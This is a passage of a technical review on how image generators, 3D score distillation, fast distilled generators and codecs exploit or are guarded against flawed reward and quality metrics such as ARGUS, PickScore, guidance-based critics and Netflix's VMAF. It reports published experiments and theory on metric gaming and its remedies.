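The share of images without faults rose from 62.16% to 85.60% according to ARGUS, and from 42.2% to 74.8% according to HumanRefiner, a model that had no role in training. A generator that had only learned to exploit ARGUS's errors would not have improved so much on HumanRefiner. In a double-blind study, people preferred the new images in 82.5% of comparisons. FID hardly changed, going from 18.42 before training to 18.35 after, so there is no sign that training made the rest of the picture worse.

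This is the best evidence in these experiments that a frozen detector can remain useful as a training target. However, it covers a limited set of faults, and the generator started from a model that already made good pictures. ARGUS would probably fail as the only reward, because a generator could avoid malformed limbs by producing images without limbs, such as a blank wall. Li and colleagues combined it with a reward for overall quality and a penalty for drift.

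### Retraining the reward when it fails

A frozen reward cannot respond to new exploits. Mao and colleagues developed a method called Adv-GRPO that updates the reward during training. They give the reward model a set of high-quality reference images and compare its average score for these with its average score for the generator's output. If the generated images score higher, they take this as a sign of hacking and retrain the reward model to score the references higher and the generated images lower. Its loss is

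−average of log R(reference) − average of log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Training of the generator then continues with the updated reward.

The test used Stable Diffusion 3 and compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO, a standard version of GRPO for such models. With PickScore as the reward, the two methods ended with almost the same score (22.78 and 22.82), but their images differed much more. Twelve trained evaluators compared pairs of images, with three judging each pair.

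| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Compared with | What evaluators judged | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Legible text | Flow-GRPO on legible text | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| DINOv2 | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

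The 85.3% comes from an experiment in which Mao and colleagues added a second reward for similarity to the reference pictures. They did not retrain the original reward, because it is a program that reads text in images and cannot be trained to favor the references. The 70.0% is the fairest measure of what retraining adds, because both methods began with the same reward.

Retraining reduced the damage from PickScore's bias but did not eliminate it. Images from Adv-GRPO with PickScore looked more attractive than those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 but had lower image quality. Some of the damage may have remained because Mao and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

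The version with DINOv2 avoided this trade-off. Mao and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained a small classifier on its features to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole picture and randomly chosen patches, so it can detect faults in composition and texture. The generator trained this way beat the original on aesthetics, image quality and match with the prompt. The setup resembles a GAN, but it trains the generator with GRPO instead of gradients from the discriminator. Like the adaptive features in AdvFD, the classifier adapts to one generator.

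The references also limit what Adv-GRPO can show about realism. They were eight pictures per prompt from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than photographs. In the tests for *RealGen*, Qwen-Image won only 18.25% of its comparisons with photographs and often produced overly smooth skin. A reward that treats Qwen-Image's pictures as the standard provides no basis for penalising smooth skin, and could even favour it. When Mao and colleagues replaced the references with anime, Stable Diffusion 3 produced anime, which shows how closely the method follows them. Photographs might work equally well as references, but the human win rates above do not test that.

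### Vetoes for known exploits

Many developers of large image models take the more practical approach of combining several rewards, looking at what goes wrong and adding checks for it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of why a single score is not enough. An image optimised for HPSv3, a newer preference model, scored highly despite having structural faults and omitting details from the prompt. A rubric, or list of separate questions about the image, exposed both problems.

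The fullest account of this approach comes from Arena Intelligence, a company that runs a public leaderboard on which people compare images from two anonymous generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference reward on about five million of these votes and used it to fine-tune FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion weights. When the reward was used alone, its score kept rising, but the generator left out more and more of what the prompts requested. Even the best version from that run won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

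They therefore added two sets of yes-or-no questions. The first set, which averages 18 questions per prompt, checks that the picture contains what the user requested. The second checks that it contains nothing unwanted, and is used only for prompts with strict specifications, because a short prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves the generator free to add details. With these rewards, the win rate rose to 64.2%.

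Ban and colleagues then examined 205 of this version's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified a style such as a storybook illustration. The second exploit would have raised a realism score. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the generator had instead drifted from realism towards anime, so a developer cannot predict one reward's exploits from another's.

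Their remedy was to train the generator again from the start with a check for each exploit. For garbled writing, a language model examines the picture itself. For drift in style, it compares the picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, because it is hard to decide from one image how much realism is too much. If a check finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward:

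new reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward relative to other images in the batch, and v is 1 if a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a check finds garbled writing in an image, a preference reward of 1.2 becomes 0, but a reward of −0.5 stays the same. The generator never earns a bonus for passing the checks. Ban and colleagues also tried giving a bonus for passing, but the win rate was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

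The veto did not improve the overall result. The version trained without it had won 64.2%, and it clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of 1,000 test prompts. The version with the veto clearly lost on 234. Both versions clearly lost on only 92 of the same prompts, so the version with the veto avoided 112 of the earlier losses but added 142 new ones. It did better on clean text, one of the things the veto was meant to fix. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Ban and colleagues ran each recipe only once.

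Since the two versions failed on different prompts, Ban and colleagues averaged the two sets of weight changes. The combined generator won 66.0% of comparisons. On the public leaderboard, where people judge, it scored 69 points higher than the original FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The generator had already gained 57 of those points before the vetoes and the averaging.

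Combining rewards and checking for known exploits can therefore improve a generator that is already strong, and people notice the improvement. But a veto covers only exploits that somebody has already seen in a trained generator's output. When Ban and colleagues moved to another generator, Ideogram 4, they found that training could badly damage its ability to write legible text, so they had to add another reward. They limit the damage from faults they have not yet found mainly by restricting how long they train. They test the generator every 30 rounds, stop at 150 and keep the version that performs best against the original.

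## Case study: using a diffusion model to guide 3D models and fast generators

A diffusion model encodes a lot about what photographs look like, so developers would like to train other systems directly on its output, without collecting human votes or labelled faults. The best-known method is score distillation sampling (SDS), which *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced to make 3D objects from text. The "score" is ∇log p(x), the gradient of the log-density, not a rating.

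### Score distillation step by step

The 3D object is a neural radiance field, a small network that returns a colour and an opacity for each point in space. A renderer combines these along each pixel's line of sight. The network starts with random weights, θ, and training repeats four steps 15,000 times:

1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render a picture x of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Choose a noise level and add fresh noise ε, which gives z = αx + σε.
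3. Use a frozen diffusion model, Google's Imagen, to estimate the noise in z, given the text prompt y.
4. Subtract the true noise from the estimate and pass the difference back through the renderer to θ.

The update is

θ ← θ − η · w · (ε̂(z; y) − ε) · ∂x/∂θ

where ε̂ is the estimate, w depends on the noise level, and ∂x/∂θ records how each pixel depends on the object's weights. Suppose the render of a corgi has a stray green speckle. The noise estimate will probably include the speckle along with the added noise. Subtracting the added noise leaves the speckle, and the update removes it.

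Poole and colleagues first tried to minimise the squared error of the noise estimate, as in ordinary diffusion training, but adjusted the picture instead of the network. This did not produce realistic images even when they adjusted pixels directly. The exact gradient includes the derivative of the diffusion network, which takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise levels. They left out this derivative, and the simpler update worked.

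### The best picture is an average

Unmodified SDS has the same weakness as density. Theis points out that SDS optimizes an image so that its noisy copies lie near a peak of the noisy data's density. Adding noise smooths the density but does not make it a measure of realism.

The static pictures from the theory section show what goes wrong. Each number x in such a picture comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If α² + σ² = 1, the best estimate of the noise in z is σz. Averaged over ε, the difference σz − ε comes to

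σα · x

With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the gradient is 0.96 for a number at 2 and −0.96 for a number at −2. Both move towards 0, as does every other number, until the picture is uniformly grey. The optimum for any Gaussian distribution is its mean.

### Guidance and the broad mixture

In practice, SDS depends on classifier-free guidance, a standard trick for making generated images follow their prompts. The computer runs the diffusion model once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

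ε̂_guided = (1 + v) · ε̂(z; y) − v · ε̂(z)

A guidance weight v of zero means no guidance. Poole and colleagues say image generation usually uses weights of 5 to 30, but they set v to 100 for DreamFusion because small weights produced over-smoothed objects. They compared weights and random seeds on two prompts and found that even larger weights caused no severe artefacts.

Theis argues that guidance is the reason SDS works. Written as a loss, the guided gradient lowers

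v · log p(z) − (1 + v) · log p(z|y)

Dividing by v leaves log p(z) − 1.01 · log p(z|y) when v is 100, which is almost exactly the logarithm of a ratio. The density without a prompt, p(z), is a mixture over all possible prompts:

p(z) = Σ p(y) · p(z|y)

The loss therefore compares the target distribution with a broad mixture of alternatives, as the universal critic does. In Theis's view, SDS succeeds because it approximates such a critic, and its success has little to do with finding peaks in a density.

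### Realism or a match with the prompt?

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation*. By Bayes' rule,

log p(z|y) − log p(z) = log p(y|z) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the picture, so guidance raises p(y|z), the probability a classifier would assign to the prompt given the picture.

Yu and colleagues separated guidance from the rest of the gradient to find out which part matters. Optimisation failed without guidance but produced detailed objects with guidance alone. Thirty participants gave 2,289 responses comparing these objects with the results of two SDS-based methods, DreamFusion and Magic3D, and 59.4% favoured guidance alone. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* that dropping everything except guidance hardly changes the results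 at high weights.

These experiments support Theis against the view that SDS works by finding density peaks. They cannot distinguish the critic explanation from the classifier explanation, because both describe the same ratio. However, the two explanations make different predictions about a garish picture of a corgi. A classifier should rate it highly because it is clearly a corgi, while a universal critic should reject it because the short description "corgi with excessive colour" fits the picture better than the distribution of corgi photographs does.

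On this point, the results favour the classifier. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that SDS often produces oversaturated and over-smoothed images. Yu and colleagues also found artefacts when they optimised flat images using guidance alone. They suspect that the 3D representation and the need to look right from many angles protect 3D objects from these artefacts, much as the frozen generator protected the search with LIQE. Poole and colleagues suggest that DreamFusion tolerates large weights because its network can only output colours within the valid range.

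DreamFusion's automatic evaluation measures how often the network CLIP picks the right caption for a render, which doesn't establish whether the render is realistic. When Poole and colleagues tested simplified versions of their method on unlit renders, the simplest version scored best, even though it had produced a bulldog with several heads.

### What the mixture leaves out

Theis's reading can accommodate the garish corgi if the mixture contains too few garish pictures. Suppose one number measures how colourful a picture is. Pictures that match the prompt follow a bell curve around 1, and all others follow one around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. One picture in a million matches. Ignoring the added noise, the guided loss is lowest at these values:

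| Mixture of alternatives | Guidance weight | Colourfulness of the best picture |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0 | 1 |
| As described | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| As described | 100 | 16 |
| With 1% of pictures from a much wider curve (standard deviation 10) | 100 | 3.5 |

Fewer than one matching picture in ten thousand has a value above 5, so the optimum of 16 is unrealistic. It would be 101 if the mixture did not include the matching pictures, which set a lower bound on the ratio. Adding a few very colourful pictures to the mixture helps much more, because excessive colour is then weaker evidence that a picture matches. Theis suggests designing the mixture more deliberately to remedy oversaturation.

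McAllister and colleagues arrive at a similar remedy through a different argument. They treat each update as a step from the distribution of the current renders towards that of real images, so the gradient should be the difference between two noise estimates, one for each distribution. SDS uses the unprompted estimate to represent the current renders, but these may be untextured shapes or blurred blobs that look nothing like an average image. Diffusion models learn from billions of captioned images, including many bad ones, so they instead describe the renders' current faults in a prompt and use the estimate for that prompt. They report more realistic results than SDS with almost no extra computation.

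An earlier method used the general negative prompt "unrealistic, blurry, low quality". McAllister and colleagues say this had limited benefit because the prompt does not describe what the picture shows. Yu and colleagues found that such negative prompts improve quality but can make the object match its own prompt less closely. In one case, clothes that should have been blue came out white. Yu and colleagues fixed this by gradually reducing the negative prompt's weight, but McAllister and colleagues found that doing so often brings the SDS artefacts back.

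Other work traces oversaturation to guidance itself. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) generated small CIFAR-10 pictures without distillation. Moderate guidance sharpened some of the cars. At a guidance setting of 10, the pictures lost fine detail and their colours became too strong, and at 20, patches of colour hid much of the car. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute oversaturation to a build-up of redundant coarse information over the sampling steps, and reduce it by giving that information less weight. This explanation does not require a critic, though it does not rule one out.

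### A second network for the current output

An engineer can also learn the distribution of the current renders, Q, instead of describing it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) do this in *ProlificDreamer* with a method called variational score distillation (VSD). They replace the true noise in SDS with the estimate of a second diffusion network, which trains on the renders while the object is taking shape:

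ε̂_real(z; y) − ε̂_current(z; y)

Each estimate is proportional to the gradient of a log-density, so the update follows ∇log p − ∇log q, computed on noisy images. This update is the noise-free sampler from the theory section, which requires q. When q is unknown, Theis shows that averaging ∇log q over all candidate distributions, weighted by how probable each is given the image, yields the gradient of log S, the mixture in the universal critic. VSD does not need this average because it learns q from the output.

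The static pictures show the benefit. In this example, a number is at x = 1, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6 as before, and the spread of the current output varies. The number moves towards 0 if the gradient is positive and away from 0 if it is negative.

| Standard deviation of current output | SDS gradient | VSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too little contrast) | 0.48 | −0.44 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.48 | 0 |
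| 2 (too much contrast) | 0.48 | 0.32 |

SDS always reduces the contrast, whereas VSD corrects it in whichever direction is needed.

Wang and colleagues tested SDS and VSD on flat images, which removes any help from the 3D representation. SDS failed at both small and large guidance weights, and at a weight of 100 its images were oversaturated and over-smoothed. VSD produced realistic images at a weight of 7.5, which is normal for image generation. This is strong evidence against treating heavily guided SDS as a general realism score.

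SDS is the special case in which Q consists of one image. If the second network fit that image perfectly, it would predict the added noise exactly, and VSD would reduce to SDS. Yet Wang and colleagues used only one object at a time in most of their 3D experiments. They suggest that VSD still helps because the second network generalises beyond the renders it was trained on. If so, part of the benefit comes from the network not fitting Q exactly.

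VSD was also only one of several improvements in ProlificDreamer. In a test on an elephant skull, a higher rendering resolution and better noise levels each added detail, and VSD then added more. VSD gave no more detail than SDS when refining an object's shape rather than its surface. *GradeADreamer* (2024) reports that a well-designed pipeline can avoid oversaturation and over-smoothing with SDS alone.

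The second network takes time to train. Wang and colleagues report that the whole process takes several hours per object on one A100 processor. McAllister and colleagues estimate that VSD adds 200–300% to the running time of SDS, and Yu and colleagues' method took one hour, compared with eight for ProlificDreamer. In Yu and colleagues' study of surface textures, 57.7% of 537 responses favoured their method, 7.9% favoured ProlificDreamer, and the rest favoured one of three other methods. That study used extra networks to align textures with the shape, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tracking Q.

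A more basic drawback is that the critic depends on Q, as in adversarial training. If training succeeds, the two estimates are nearly equal, so VSD doesn't produce a function that could score the next object.

### From 3D objects to fast generators

The method suits fast image generators better, because they produce as many different pictures as the second network needs. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) describes how developers adapted VSD to turn slow diffusion models into generators that need only one or a few steps. The best-known version is distribution matching distillation (DMD). *Phased DMD* (2025) explains that DMD uses three networks, which usually start from the same weights: the frozen original model, the fast generator, and a tracking network that learns from the fast generator's output. The gradient is again the difference between two noise estimates.

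In theory, this lowers D_KL[Q‖P], averaged over noise levels. In practice, developers apply guidance to the original model's estimate but not to the tracking network's, which the theory does not justify. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits the resulting gradient into two parts:

matching: ε̂_real(z; y) − ε̂_current(z; y)

guidance: v · (ε̂_real(z; y) − ε̂_real(z))

The guidance part is the fixed ratio that Theis compares to a universal critic, and the matching part depends on Q. Training on each part separately is therefore a good test of what a fixed ratio can do.

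Guidance alone quickly produced a generator that made good pictures in few steps. With further training, the pictures became oversaturated and noisy, their variance kept increasing, and training collapsed. Matching alone was stable but gave much worse pictures, while combining the two kept training stable and gave good pictures. The fixed ratio therefore gave the generator a useful direction at first but failed under continued optimisation.

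To see how matching prevents the collapse, the researchers trained a generator on guidance alone, while the tracking network learned from the generator's output without influencing it. The generator developed a fine checkerboard pattern. When the researchers added noise to one of these pictures and had each network remove it, the original model's reconstruction had no checkerboard, but the tracking network's did. The difference between the two reconstructions would therefore have pushed the generator to remove the pattern. In Theis's terms, the tracking network adds the missing alternative to the comparison as soon as the generator starts producing it.

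A much simpler penalty, which kept each picture's mean and variance close to those of real images, also prevented the collapse. The pictures were noticeably worse than those made with matching, so the faults must involve more than brightness and contrast. An adversarial discriminator removed some artefacts, but training still collapsed after 4,000 steps.

Guidance and matching work best at different noise levels. Heavy noise hides everything except composition and broad areas of colour, so estimates made at that level affect only those features. In a generator with several steps, the later steps need guidance only for detail that earlier steps have not settled. Matching has to cover all noise levels to correct oversaturation from earlier steps. Fifteen people compared three versions of a four-step generator. They ranked the version that set noise levels this way first in 59.8% of cases, and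 described its pictures as more detailed and less "greasy".

### Remaining faults in 2026

Tracking Q still takes a lot of computation. *SGMD* (2026) explains that the tracking network often needs several updates for each generator update. With fewer, it lags behind the generator and training becomes unstable. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) steadies the network by requiring its predictions at neighbouring noise levels to agree. In November, *eDMD* (2026) showed that training the tracking network on a generator's intermediate pictures can distort the comparison. Training it only on finished pictures gave better four-step generators with all four models tested.

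Distilled generators also tend to lose variety. D_KL[Q‖P] is an average over the generator's own output, so pictures it never makes do not enter the calculation. If half of all cat photographs show black cats and a generator draws only those, but draws them perfectly, the divergence is just 1 bit. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) links this preference for the most common kinds of picture to the oversaturation of distilled video. *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026) addresses the same fault, along with a loss of variation over time.

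Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *sDMD* that the original model's gradients can be unreliable where real images are rare. This is a serious limitation for a realism score, since the most unrealistic images most need correcting. They add a term that compares whole batches by how far generated samples must move to match target ones. This gives outlying samples a direction even where the density gradient does not. With two to four steps, their generators did better than other distilled generators on several benchmarks and produced more varied output than an established version of DMD.

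SDS is still in use. *CP4D* (2026), a paper on generating moving 3D scenes, describes it as a widely used way to get guidance from a diffusion model without computing likelihoods.

Little practical work appears to have been done on the universal critic. Theis proposed improving SDS with a designed mixture and with losses computed jointly over a batch. McAllister and colleagues' descriptions of faults resemble the designed mixture, and the batch term in *sDMD* partly resembles the batch losses, but neither was meant as a universal critic. A direct test would freeze a mixture that includes oversaturated, blurred and checkerboard pictures, then optimise against it for as long as guidance alone took to collapse.

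## Case study: image and video compression

A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that writes a picture to a file and a decoder that turns the file back into a picture. Theis's loss for compression adds up file size, distance from the original and realism. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) worked out how far a codec can improve one of these before another gets worse.

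### Rate, distortion and realism

Let X be the original, Y the decoded picture and Q the distribution of decoded pictures. Blau and Michaeli define

R(D, s) = the smallest I(X; Y) for which the average d(X, Y) ≤ D and the divergence between P and Q ≤ s

The mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how many bits of information Y gives about X and sets a lower limit on file size. D is the permitted distortion and s the permitted lack of realism. If s is unlimited, this is Claude Shannon's classical rate-distortion function. Blau and Michaeli prove that tightening either limit never lowers the required rate. They also prove that perfect realism (s = 0) requires extra bits at some levels of distortion, for nearly any distance d. A better full-reference metric therefore cannot remove the conflict between low distortion and realism.

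Suppose a striped shirt has one white row of pixels (255) in every four, the other rows are black (0), and the stripes are equally likely to start in any of four positions. If the file records the stripes but not their position, the decoder can output the average of the four possible shirts, which is a plain dark grey. It can also pick one of the four at random, which gives a striped shirt whose stripes usually don't line up with the original. The table gives the mean squared error of each choice.

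| Bits spent on the position | Average of the remaining possibilities | One remaining possibility, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,192 | 24,384 |
| 1 | 8,128 | 16,256 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The random shirt has exactly twice the error of the grey one. The original and the random shirt differ from the average by the same amount, and because the two are independent, their squared differences add up. Blau and Michaeli use this fact to prove that, at any bit rate, perfect realism at most doubles the lowest possible squared error. With enough bits, the conflict between realism and low error disappears, so it matters most for small files.

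A decoder can also mix the grey shirt and the random one in equal parts, which restores half the contrast and raises the error by only a quarter, to 15,240. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe how this kind of mixing gives the best possible trade-off under squared error when realism means matching the distribution of whole sequences and the decoder shares no randomness with the encoder. A developer could therefore keep one encoder and let the user set the balance between accuracy and realism at the decoder.

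### The puzzle of shared randomness

A third way to decode the shirt is to always start the stripes in the first row. The error is again 24,384, and each shirt looks fine. A viewer would not care that the stripes start in the same row across thousands of pictures, but a divergence between P and Q would be large. A codec that has to match P exactly therefore needs some source of randomness.

The decoder can generate random numbers privately or share them with the encoder in advance. Information theorists call shared random numbers common randomness and don't count them toward the file's size. Shared numbers are more useful than private ones because the encoder can tailor its message to the random details the decoder will use. The next table, calculated from formulas that Chen and Khisti collect, shows the benefit for long sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1.

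| Bits per number | Lowest squared error | Perfect realism, private randomness | Perfect realism, unlimited common randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.129 |

At one bit per number, perfect realism doubles the error, but it adds only 7% if the encoder and decoder share random bits, known as common randomness. This requires a lot of shared bits. According to Hamdi and Gündüz, the amount needed for many distributions is the entropy of the source minus the bit rate. If photographs take 500,000 bits each under a perfect model and a codec compresses them to 50,000, the encoder and decoder would need to share 450,000 fresh random bits for every photograph. Generating those bits from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator would not satisfy the theory.

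Hamdi and Gündüz know of no neural codec whose developers have reported needing anything like this. Requiring only that each pixel have the right distribution on its own would remove the need for common randomness, but that requirement is too weak. If the data were fair coin tosses, a codec that output only 0101… and 1010…, equally often, would count as perfectly realistic.

### Critics that see a limited number of pictures

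*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* resolves the puzzle by replacing the comparison of distributions with critics that evaluate one decoded picture or a batch of them. The codec must satisfy every critic whose score a computer can approximate from below.

The construction behind the result uses a long list of pictures, drawn once from P and given to both the encoder and the decoder. To compress a photograph, the encoder finds a suitable picture on the list and sends its number. Every output looks realistic because it came from P, and the codec is deterministic once the list is drawn. With 1,000-bit files, the list has 2^1,000 entries. As with the generator that memorised a million photographs, repeats would eventually reveal that the outputs come from a fixed list, but if every entry is equally likely, that takes about 2^500 pictures.

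The main theorem makes this precise for sequences of n independent symbols from a finite alphabet. The source distribution must be computable and give every symbol a positive probability, and the target rate must be below the entropy of the source. The batch size B may grow with n, but more slowly than any exponential, so that log(B)/n tends to zero. Batches of n^100 or 2^√n pictures meet this condition, but batches of 2^(n/100) do not. Under these conditions, codecs with no randomness can reach the same trade-off between rate and distortion as codecs with unlimited common randomness. For each critic, the average score of the decoded batches stays below a fixed bound as n grows.

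A companion theorem covers the opposite extreme, where the batch size B grows faster than the number of possible sequences. Satisfying the critics then becomes equivalent to matching P exactly, and common randomness is useful again. There are 2^1,572,864 possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. How much randomness a codec needs for batch sizes between the two extremes is an open question.

Photographs are not sequences of independent symbols, and the ceilings on the critic's score could be high for pictures of ordinary size. A further theorem requires neither independence nor long sequences. It applies to any finite set of images with a computable distribution that gives each image a positive probability, and to a given critic that receives B of them. The decoder is deterministic and shares no randomness with the encoder. One part of the bound on the critic's score limits the chance that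 two pictures in the batch get the same file. It is proportional to B²/2^R, where R is the file size in bits. With a million pictures and 1,000-bit files, this ratio is about 10^-289. Another part depends on how often a picture needs more bits than the file allows. This part may be substantial for real photographs, since a crowded street needs many more bits than a clear sky.

The theorems show that codecs without common randomness can look realistic, so theory and practice don't contradict each other. They don't explain why developers leave common randomness out. Developers may never have tried it, or their codecs may be so far from the theoretical limits that the gain would be invisible. Testing these explanations would require training the same codec with fresh shared noise, with fixed noise and with no noise.

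### How learned codecs produce texture

One experiment covers two of those three conditions. In *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024) modified C3, a codec that trains a very small decoder for each picture and stores the decoder's weights in the file. They gave this decoder arrays of noise from a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. They call the arrays common randomness, but the noise never changes, so in the theory's terms the decoder is still deterministic.

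The fixed noise helped, mostly at low bit rates. Without it, the decoder had to build every texture from regular structures such as straight lines, which worked for a tiled roof but not for grass. A small decoder seems to need an irregular pattern as input, and the pattern can be the same for every picture. This agrees with the theorems, although Ballé and colleagues did not test fresh noise.

Their larger change was to the loss. C3 normally minimises squared error, and they replaced this with Wasserstein distortion, which compares the statistics of small neighbourhoods. For each feature of a neural network called VGG, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation ν around every point in both pictures and computes

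√((μ − μ′)² + (ν − ν′)²)

Wasserstein distortion is the square root of the one-feature Fréchet distance, applied to a patch of a picture instead of a collection of images. For example, if brightness is the only feature and a patch of the original has the values 0, 255, 0, 255, a decoder that outputs 255, 0, 255, 0 gets every pixel wrong. Its squared error is 65,025 per pixel, compared with 16,256 for uniform grey. Under Wasserstein distortion, the swapped stripes score zero and the grey scores 127.5. A parameter σ sets the size of the patch, and as σ shrinks to zero, the measure becomes an ordinary point-by-point comparison.

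Ballé and colleagues then ran a human study of ten compression methods on 41 photographs, at up to three bit rates each. Raters saw a crop of the original beside two decoded versions and chose the one that looked more similar to it. C3 with Wasserstein distortion and HiFiC, whose training includes an adversarial loss from a discriminator, both did much better than the codecs trained on squared error. HiFiC was slightly better than C3, but its decoder needs over a hundred times as much computation as C3's. CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model, did only about as well as VVC, a conventional codec. This result is weak evidence about newer diffusion decoders, because CDC is a single codec from 2023 and raters judging similarity to the original may have penalized invented detail.

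HiFiC and C3 differ in almost every respect, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Comparing versions of C3 trained with different losses is a better guide. Raters clearly preferred the version trained on Wasserstein distortion to those trained on squared error, MS-SSIM or LPIPS. LPIPS was unstable as a loss until Ballé and colleagues mixed it with squared error in equal parts. The 44-network comparison also includes respected metrics that are awkward to use as training targets.

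Wasserstein distortion also predicted the ratings unusually well. Across the 29 combinations of method and bit rate, its correlation with human preference was 0.94, compared with 0.71 for LPIPS and 0.36 for PSNR. Some of those combinations used codecs trained to minimise Wasserstein distortion, and people liked their images too, so the metric remained useful even when it was optimised directly. This was a restricted test, though, because the files were small and the original was always available for comparison.

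The search still found a weakness. With the same σ everywhere, the codec treated lettering on a camera lens as texture and replaced it with similar-looking but illegible marks. Ballé and colleagues fixed this by adding a second network that predicts where people will look and using a smaller σ there, but text in the background remained illegible.

The choice of features matters as well. In *FaceNet versus VGG Features in Wasserstein Distortion for Face Image Compression*, Wang and Ballé (2026) replaced VGG with layers of FaceNet, a network trained to tell people apart. They used Cool-Chic, a codec in the same family as C3 that now includes Wasserstein distortion in its default perceptual setting. Eight participants compared the FaceNet and VGG versions of 20 face photographs at the same average file size, and chose the FaceNet version in 116 of 160 comparisons (72.5%). Two of the participants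 were the authors, and without them the share was 70%. The FaceNet versions had sharper outlines around eyes and glasses, but skin lost its texture, and in one picture the codec replaced the eyes with dark horizontal bars. Wang and Ballé did not balance the weights of the two sets of features, so the weighting may explain part of the preference.

Designers of video codecs must also choose whether to measure realism one frame at a time or across frames. If the loss compares the joint distribution of all frames so far, motion is more consistent, but Chen and Khisti report that an error in one frame tends to persist in later frames. If the loss compares each frame separately, the codec can correct its errors, but motion is somewhat less consistent. A newer loss compares each frame together with the frames already decoded, which reduces both problems.

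### Why Netflix changed its metric

Companies that stream video rely on automatic metrics to choose between codecs, because they cannot ask people to watch every encode. The best known is VMAF, which Netflix developed with university partners. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a de facto standard for the video industry. It is a full-reference metric that combines several simpler quality measures using a model fitted to human ratings. VMAF doesn't measure realism, but people have optimised against it harder than against any realism score.

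The trouble came from sharpening and contrast. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, traces it to two of the component measures. One of them, VIF, models each part of the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. Compression usually removes detail, so g is below 1. Raising the contrast by half makes g equal to 1.5. In simplified form, for one part of the picture, the measure is

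VIF = log₂(1 + g²S / (1 + v)) / log₂(1 + S)

where S is the strength of the original signal and v the added noise, both relative to the noise in human vision. With S = 15, an untouched picture gives 4/4 = 1. With g = 1.5 and no added noise, the result is 5.12/4, or 1.28, so the altered picture beats the original.

Netflix's remedy, the "no enhancement gain" mode (NEG), stops g from exceeding 1 and puts a similar limit on the other measure. Li tried both versions on the first frame of a standard test video, with the usual cap of 100 switched off.

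| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with the AV1 encoder libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The two metrics rank the last two rows in opposite order. Yet on two databases of compressed video with human ratings, the scores correlated equally well with the ratings whether NEG was on or off. Li presents this as evidence that the repair did no harm. It also means those databases could not have revealed the fault, because they contained ordinary compression and scaling but no videos sharpened to raise the score.

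In the memo, Li accepts that enhancement can make a video look better when used well, and that ordinary VMAF can reward this improvement. Li objects that VMAF keeps rising when the enhancement is overdone, and argues that a codec comparison should measure compression alone.

### Raising the score without improving the picture

Researchers outside Netflix had already found the weakness. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) warned that developers could use such changes to cheat in codec comparisons. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) measured how much the score could be raised. They applied standard filters to 618 videos and searched for the settings that raised VMAF most, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. The most effective filter, which raises contrast region by region, increased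 the score by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

They then showed original and processed versions of six videos to 114 people. In direct comparisons, people chose the original 58.3% of the time, although the processed versions had much higher VMAF scores. Most filters left the quality unchanged or made it worse. The exception was tone mapping, which redistributes brightness and ranked above the original, so a higher score sometimes accompanied a better picture, though not a more faithful one.

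NEG was harder to exploit, but a combination of sharpening and brightness correction still raised its scores by 5.93% on average over 22 compressed videos, and by 23.6% in the worst case. The repair had removed the largest known fault but left smaller ones that a search could still find.

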